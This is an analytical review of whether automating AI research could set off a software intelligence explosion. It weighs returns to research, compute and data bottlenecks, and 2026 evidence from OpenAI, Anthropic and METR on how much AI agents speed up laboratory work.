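- **Research.** AI can write code, find bugs and analyse results quickly, and many copies can work at once. But if an experiment has to train a model for two weeks to show whether an idea works, faster analysis saves little.
- **Pretraining.** Better algorithms can produce the same model with half the computation, and so in half the time. That uses up a gain that could have gone into a more capable model.
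- **Reinforcement learning.** A model has to attempt a task before a program can score the attempt. Long tasks therefore make for long rounds, unless the model itself runs faster.
- **Testing.** Automated tests can run in parallel. Some faults show up only after long use, and a company that wants human judgement has to wait for humans. It could save this time by testing less, but it would then know less about the system that builds the next one.

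Davidson estimates how much acceleration would slow if developers shortened training runs to keep pretraining from becoming a bottleneck. His rough best guess is that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The time for a training run has to halve as well, or it will hold up the cycle. Developers can halve it by using one extra doubling of efficiency to shorten the run. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

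This is much milder than the threefold delay in Davidson's spreadsheet model, because the spreadsheet starts with 100-day training runs when software progress is already ten times as fast as today. The milder figure assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along, so the delay depends on how suddenly full automation arrives. Both calculations also assume that a run can finish sooner if it needs less computation. That eventually stops being true, because some training steps have to follow others.

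### How many years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much progress better software alone would bring once AI can fully automate AI research. They measured this in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, which includes progress from more computing power.

The model's results depend on three inputs. The first is how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, with a range of 2 to 32 times and a median of 8. The second is r, the return to research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. The third is the ceiling on software efficiency, assumed to be between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point. Progress in the model gets harder as software approaches this ceiling. The model was run many times with values drawn from these ranges.

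They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

The first of these results could come from the initial speed-up alone. If better software accounted for half of recent progress, an eightfold speed-up in software would bring four years of overall progress in one year, even if the pace never rose again. Ten years of progress in one would take an initial speed-up of about twentyfold or a loop that accelerates strongly. The 60 per cent figure therefore depends largely on the estimated initial speed-up, which is a judgement about laboratories that don't exist yet. The range for r includes values on both sides of the threshold, which is appropriate given how uncertain the estimates are.

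The ceiling on efficiency is the least certain input. Davidson interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain, and had others review the results. In a later discussion on LessWrong, he accepted that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range should also put more probability on explosions that stop early, since there may be fewer than six factors of ten left to gain.

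### Where progress would stop

Forethought lists several points at which an explosion could stop before reaching the limits of intelligence, though people who discuss one sometimes assume it would get that far.

One limit is the current kind of algorithm. Even the best possible neural network may perform far worse than the best possible algorithm on the same chips, and an AI that is very good at refining neural networks might never find that algorithm. Hardware has limits too. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes a physical limit called Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Better hardware could raise the limit on what software can do, but not quickly.

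Data could also impose a ceiling, since people leave much of what they know unwritten, and greater efficiency can't recover information that isn't in the training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data will get harder to improve once AI surpasses the human experts who now supply the best of it, but argues that this slows every later step by roughly the same factor. In Solomonoff's example, if every doubling took 50 per cent longer, the total would be six years instead of four, and each doubling would still take half as long as the last. The argument assumes that this factor stays constant. If data got harder to improve with every generation, the later steps could stop getting shorter.

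Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose games in which its opponent starts with too large an advantage, and could not predict some chaotic systems.

The distance to the ceiling affects how much of the explosion happens before anyone notices a slowdown. A common way to model a ceiling K is to subtract a small term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

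If the ceiling K is a million times the starting level of A, it slows growth by only 1 per cent even after A has risen 10,000-fold. If K is ten times the starting level, it slows growth by 10 per cent immediately. A high ceiling therefore hardly affects the early stages, but a low one could prevent an explosion even if r is well above one.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency, the variable in the equation, may also not bring the growth in capability that people care about. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if models reach a hard limit on what they can do, efficiency could keep accelerating while capability does not. Laboratories would then need less and less compute to get the same abilities.

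### Why a constant speed-up would matter

Even a constant speed-up, with no further acceleration, could have large effects. If progress were ten times faster, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Forethought worries that such gaps would encourage a winner-take-all contest, and that larger jumps between models would leave society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Safety research might speed up too, but legislation and public debate probably wouldn't keep pace.

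An intelligence explosion could have effects well beyond AI. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years, and list new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the possible results. Sceptics about a runaway explosion can accept much of this. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, but he still expects very rapid progress. He disagrees with believers in a fast takeoff mainly about how the rate of progress would change over time.

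A smaller speed-up may already have happened. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, reports METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, since sceptics point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster.

### Why measurements now can't settle it

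Suppose a laboratory's main measure of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If this alarming pattern continued, capability would be about 300 times as high after a year. But it would still be finite at every date, so rising monthly growth rates do not by themselves imply a singularity.

Both conditions in the theorem concern infinitely many rounds, but no measurement covers more than a few. A loop that accelerates now may slow down when some input runs short, and one that is too weak now may strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. The loop strength of 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply is therefore weak evidence about a laboratory in which AI does nearly everything.

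Noisy measurements make this worse if returns are close to the threshold. Forethought still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against it, but would also look at whether the elasticity is rising and how far generation times could fall. Generation times are easier to observe than elasticity, since a company knows when its training runs start and finish. Forethought suggests governments might require frontier laboratories to report them, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores the model's attempts.

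## Whether computing power and data hold the loop back

Even with very short rounds of improvement, a laboratory still has to test its ideas by training models. Jones's equation leaves out these experiments, because its only input is research labour. If a laboratory automates its researchers but gets no new chips, it could soon have a million AI researchers waiting for experiments to finish, and a second million would add almost nothing. Progress would then stop speeding up, even with a return to research well above one.

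### How far labour can replace chips

This objection depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing computing power. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per researcher. A high σ means the company can easily swap one for the other. If σ is zero, it needs them in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

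The standard formula assumes that σ is the same for every mix of the two inputs:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. When σ is one, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a laboratory starts with one unit of each. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If only labour grows, 1/L approaches zero but 1/K stays at one, so effort can at most double. At σ = 1, F is the square root of K × L, so effort can grow without limit as labour increases, and a hundredfold increase in labour gives ten times the effort.

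| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson sets out the objection with a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI makes software progress only about 30 times as fast. That cap could still allow a fast takeoff, since a decade of software progress at the present pace would take four months. But the table also shows that getting even halfway to the cap takes about 10,000 times the labour.

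The conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware change sharply at σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive them for AI that can fully replace human researchers:

- If σ is above one, the return to research, r, has to exceed one, just as it does when labour is the only input.
- If σ is exactly one, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed one.
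- If σ is below one, ideas have to get easier to find as algorithms improve. A fixed human staff could then set off an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

In the middle case, Ho and Whitfill put computing power's weight in AI research at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour, so r would have to exceed three for an explosion. None of their central estimates of r for AI software is that high, including those that seemed comfortably high enough before.

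### What the laboratories' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2023. Their 27 observations run to 2024, and each covers one company in one year. For each, they collected or estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. They then checked how computing power per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to computing.

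Their first version measures computing power as a quantity of arithmetic and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace chips. Their second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, on the assumption that researchers learn little about big models from tiny ones. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value isn't possible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

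| Sample or method | σ for plain computing power | σ for frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of price | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two versions conflict because they use different prices for computing. Over the decade, computing took a growing share of the companies' budgets. The first version uses the price of a unit of arithmetic, which fell sharply relative to wages. On that measure, the companies were moving towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if computing could replace labour. The second uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment, which rose relative to wages because the largest training runs grew so quickly. By this measure, the companies spent more on computing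 even as its price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That is a little generous for the first version, because calculating prices differently moves σ from well above the important threshold of one to just below it.

The weakest data are on research computing. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. This fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance, so the second version estimates the effect of a quantity that never changes in the data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

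The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as training. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development computing in 2024. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. The proportion was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

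If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not bias σ. But if laboratories have shifted towards or away from experimentation over time, both estimates could be off. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

AI companies' continued purchases of chips are some evidence against a very low σ for plain computing power. Their computing power has outgrown their staff by orders of magnitude. If σ were 0.5, the shortage of people would by now have made extra chips nearly worthless, yet the companies keep buying them. This is much weaker evidence against the frontier version, because the largest runs were growing too, and the companies may have needed most of the new chips just to keep running the same number of large experiments.

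### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill think that this kind of statistical work has produced most of the insight it can, and that experiments would now teach us more. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much progress each makes. They would also test whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs still work in large ones, and separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. They accept that finding out what works at frontier scale requires paying for a frontier-scale run.

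In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted laboratories to produce evidence from trials with randomised budgets. Because such trials are expensive, they propose two substitutes. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A laboratory could run the survey cheaply and immediately, though managers may not know the answer.

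### Getting more out of the same chips

Researchers can run more useful experiments on the same chips if they can learn from smaller runs. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version includes a factor for how well they can do this. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size run, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. A constant factor doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, but if AI keeps getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the factor rises and the bottleneck eases without new hardware.

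AI could also make better use of computing power by choosing experiments better. Laboratories spend most of their research computing on runs that never become products, and many of those runs presumably fail or teach little. A researcher who could skip half of them without missing anything would in effect double the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that AI could reduce the number of experiments needed, but nobody knows how many even a perfect researcher would need.

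Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If an experiment involves training a model to a fixed level of ability, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so the bottleneck disappears. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training run, more efficient algorithms don't let the same chips run more of them. The disagreement over σ is largely about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

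Faster code also helps, up to a point. In their cost estimates for the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's theoretical peak speed. Perfect code would therefore speed up pretraining about three- to sevenfold, and experiments perhaps more, since they waste more time. A sevenfold gain would be very valuable, but a laboratory could make it only once. AI can already find such savings, though the early ones were small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

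### Algorithms that need large training runs

Researchers can learn more from small experiments if good ideas look good at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the sort of scaling test that Ho and Whitfill ask for. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

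They started with a small modern language model and swapped out its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements tested together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even after they added generous estimates from other research for what they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was under a hundredfold.

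Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design common before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels in their tests, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. If the trend holds at larger scales, the transformer's advantage would be about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs. At the scale of 2023's runs, even an older version of the transformer would have a 352-fold advantage.

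The second scale-dependent change came in 2022, when researchers found a better way to divide computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. By 2023 this had produced a further 3.7-fold gain. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted produced a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together with the gain from the first change, these come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale.

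The largest model tested had only 29 million weights, so the extrapolation is long, and a modest error in the LSTM's trend would change the figure of 352 a great deal. Better settings might also have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. Still, the gap clearly widened within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested. Cunningham and colleagues consider it settled that the usual model, in which an algorithm gives the same proportional gain at every scale, is wrong.

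A loop with fixed training compute would miss some of the gains included in estimates of algorithmic progress, because those gains depend on larger training runs. After 2017 the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing as companies built larger models, with no new invention needed. Estimates of algorithmic progress count that growth as new efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger transformers that all use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

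It also lowers estimates of the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If research effort triples every year, as they assume when they calibrate the loop, those gains give r values of about 0.37 and 0.83. Neither is high enough for fully automated research to speed itself up. But both estimates cover only pretraining up to 2023, so they leave out reinforcement learning and the models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using up to ten times the pretraining compute.

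Scale dependence also weakens the case for smaller experiments. An algorithm might look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the existing one, and still be the better choice for a large model. A laboratory that screened its ideas only with small runs would reject it.

In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme version, training compute limits what better algorithms can do. They write this as C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability goes from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until T grows too.

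Their more hopeful explanation, that researchers looked for such algorithms because training runs kept growing, is the best reply. Economists call it directed technical change when inventors work on whatever current conditions reward. Academic groups with few chips already look for better small-scale methods, and AI researchers on fixed hardware would have good reason to do the same. This explanation of the past is plausible, but it doesn't show that equally good algorithms for fixed hardware exist.

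A leading laboratory also has a lot of hardware to work with, even if the amount stays fixed. If an AI there invented something as good as the transformer, the laboratory would immediately get the full benefit of using it at large scale. This gain would be a single jump that wouldn't keep growing by itself, but a few such jumps in quick succession would look a lot like an intelligence explosion.

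### How fast computing power is growing

The supply of AI chips is still growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is fast, but slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown since then, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

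The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company used its new income and funding to sign contracts for several more gigawatts of capacity. This loop from revenue to chips is the strongest argument against a compute bottleneck over the next few years.

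OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep expanding their computing power at the current rate for long. Together they used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20 per cent share becomes about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the whole industry's. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

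Growth in chips can also make the imbalance worse. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, and its raw computing capacity 2.6-fold. Newer chips are especially good at running finished models. The number of AI agents available to do research may therefore be growing faster than the number of experiments they can run.

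If σ is below one, the computing power available for experiments eventually limits the rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory has more AI researchers than it can use, its experimental computing power quadruples every year, and r is one. Algorithmic efficiency would then also quadruple every year. This is faster than the tripling in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, but the growth rate would not increase, and it would last only as long as the chip supply kept growing at that rate. If the experiments also have to grow with the largest training run, efficiency would grow more slowly than this.

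### Whether better algorithms are really better data

AI researchers could run all the experiments they want and still lack training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Developers have become much better at filtering pretraining text, and they spend heavily on examples and practice tasks for post-training. If this work produced most of the measured efficiency gains, many AI researchers with clever ideas about network design would be working on the less important part of the problem.

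For pretraining, the evidence suggests that better data accounts for some of the efficiency gains but not most of them. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data in their experiments. They cite a large comparison in which the best new dataset was reportedly ten times as efficient as older ones, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. In their small-scale total of about 76-fold, they allow a factor of three for better data, which is a quarter of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Better data might also explain some of the remaining 6.5-fold difference between their large-scale total and the earlier estimate of 22,000.

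Post-training could be different, but there is much less evidence about it. Laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, and most of the growth in post-training came after the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Millidge's claim could well be closer to the truth for post-training.

Even if he is right, data would not necessarily stop the loop, because AI can help make it. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering was probably a one-time gain, but that the supply of post-training data could keep growing and may be easier to automate. They also cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, making a fixed stock of text more useful each year. Models can get worse when they train on synthetic data from other models, but using a program to reject wrong answers removes part of that risk.

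Some data has to come from outside the laboratory. An AI can write 10,000 programming exercises with tests overnight, but it can't generate real data on how patients respond to a new drug. Companies get some outside data when customers use their models, so revenue growth can contribute to the loop in a second way, though this data arrives only as fast as customers act.

AI research needs relatively little of this outside data. Every experiment in a laboratory produces a record of what somebody tried and whether it worked, and researchers can measure directly whether code runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a shortage of data could hold back AI's practical abilities in the rest of the economy while its ability to improve algorithms keeps accelerating.

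## How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

If AI research needs little data from outside, the speed of the feedback loop depends heavily on how much AI already helps researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026, but they are easy to misread because they measure different things. The hours that AI systems run are an input to research, while lines of code and numbers of experiments are measures of activity. The feedback loop depends on results, which here means producing better models sooner, and a laboratory could increase its inputs and activity tenfold without getting results much faster.

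### Running time and spending

OpenAI has given the most detail about research inputs, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Its researchers use coding agents, which can write and run programs for hours. Before June 2026, these agents' combined running time was less than the hours the research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

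Spending has grown just as quickly. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in August and $2,400 a day in October. In October, a tenth of the researchers ran agents that cost at least $23,000 a day.

These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running, but they don't measure research progress. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time, added up across agents that often work at the same time. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in that time.

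### Code and experiments

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The true share is probably a little higher, because the rest includes lines that simpler programs generated or that the company couldn't attribute. But this share doesn't measure how much time Claude saves, because an engineer who spends an hour explaining and checking a program that she could have written in an hour saves no time, even if Claude wrote all of it.

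The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have taken on. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so they did not speed up development of the next model by that much.

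The number of experiments researchers run is a more direct measure of research progress than the amount of code they write. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on one of its main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions, which suggests that agents have removed some delays.

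### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates vary a great deal with the kind of work, according to further figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report. Some of the categories below overlap.

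| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communicating findings and decisions | 69% |
| Analysing results | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish. This makes the judgments more reliable, but such tasks may also be easier for agents. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, so the unaided rates in the November report are a better guide to what agents can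 do alone.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could substantially change the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. For example, if success rates stay at 79 per cent for monitoring tasks and 25 per cent for hard coding tasks, increasing monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths raises the overall rate from 36 to 57 per cent. OpenAI found that the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, grew notably between January and August. Changes in delegation can also lower the overall rate, because researchers who come to trust their agents give them harder problems. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this distortion, but tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty.

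Anthropic has a similar measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks that its staff gave Claude. It reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The company cautions that changes in workload can move the rate in the short run. The rate also leaves out faults that engineers discover later. Since Anthropic doesn't sort these tasks by length, its 76 per cent can't be compared with OpenAI's 46.

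### Who supplies the ideas

Agents could do most of the work and still depend on people for the ideas that make a new model better. OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the central ideas behind two recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models.

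This evidence is sparse and relies on people's memories of who thought of what. The difference between the two models also covers only one area and a couple of months. Still, the evidence fits OpenAI's finding that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents produce. One pretraining researcher still felt better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

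### What trials found

The best way to measure how much AI helps people is to choose at random which tasks they can use it for. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers worked on mature software projects that they had known for five years on average. Their tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers thought AI had sped them up, and on average overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

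Developers who know a project that well have less to gain from an AI assistant, and the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The trial is therefore poor evidence about how much AI helps now, though it is much better evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found signs of a speed-up. Ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. By then the method was failing, partly because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the study missed tasks that would have shown a large gain. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR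 had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. METR concluded that the results probably understate the benefit but couldn't say by how much.

### Why self-reports run high

Most of the recent evidence comes from surveys, because trials are becoming unworkable. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. Their median estimate was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

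The gap arises partly because people take on different work once AI makes it quick. Suppose a researcher used to complete one analysis a day. With AI, the analysis takes half a day, and she spends the other half on an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. She has done three days' work in one, so she might report a threefold speed-up. But if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the value of her day's work has barely risen.

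People also remember the tasks where AI helped most. In a separate analysis of seven of its staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analysis excludes work they did without it, so its author treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

Seven people in the larger survey estimated at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 40-point error in the earlier trial.

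The survey has weaknesses of its own, such as a response rate of about 2 per cent among people METR emailed, but its trend is still informative. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026. If the ECI rose by about 14 points over that year, the median estimate grew by roughly 3 per cent per point, far below the 15 per cent that the loop would require.

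Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

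OpenAI asked 101 research staff, in separate questions, how much of their team's headcount and how much of its computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of headcount and 30 per cent of computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The figure would be lower if a team's last few members contribute less than its first. The estimate still relies on guesses about a hypothetical trade, but it is closer to METR's survey than to Anthropic's poll.

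### From a faster researcher to a faster laboratory

Even a correct figure for how much AI speeds up one researcher's tasks can overstate the gain for a whole project, because the parts that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days become 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster.

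| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share goes 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

After the tenfold speed-up in the example, the work that AI doesn't help with takes up 20 of the 28 days, or 71 per cent of the time. Extending AI to more of the work would therefore save much more time than improving it at the work it already does. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude produced more code than people could review in time. The company then had Claude review proposed changes as well, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The law's limit on the overall speed-up depends on how work is divided between people and AI, which laboratories keep changing.

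Limited computing power for experiments reduces the gain further. If labour has a third of the weight in AI research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is one, a fourfold increase in effective labour on the same chips multiplies research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. A twelvefold increase multiplies it by 2.3. Staff could therefore be right that AI makes them far more productive, even if their laboratory advances only about twice as fast.

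### Whether the models are improving faster

The most direct test of a speedup is whether models have been improving faster. A common measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic notes that this horizon has recently been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, 90 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

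These figures don't support the idea that AI's own research caused the change. They imply a doubling time of 2.7 months in the first year and four months in the second, so progress was faster before Claude wrote much of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI compared several curves for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the time horizon and the ECI. The arrival of reasoning models seems to have caused this acceleration. People invented these models, and a single invention can raise the rate of progress without a feedback loop.

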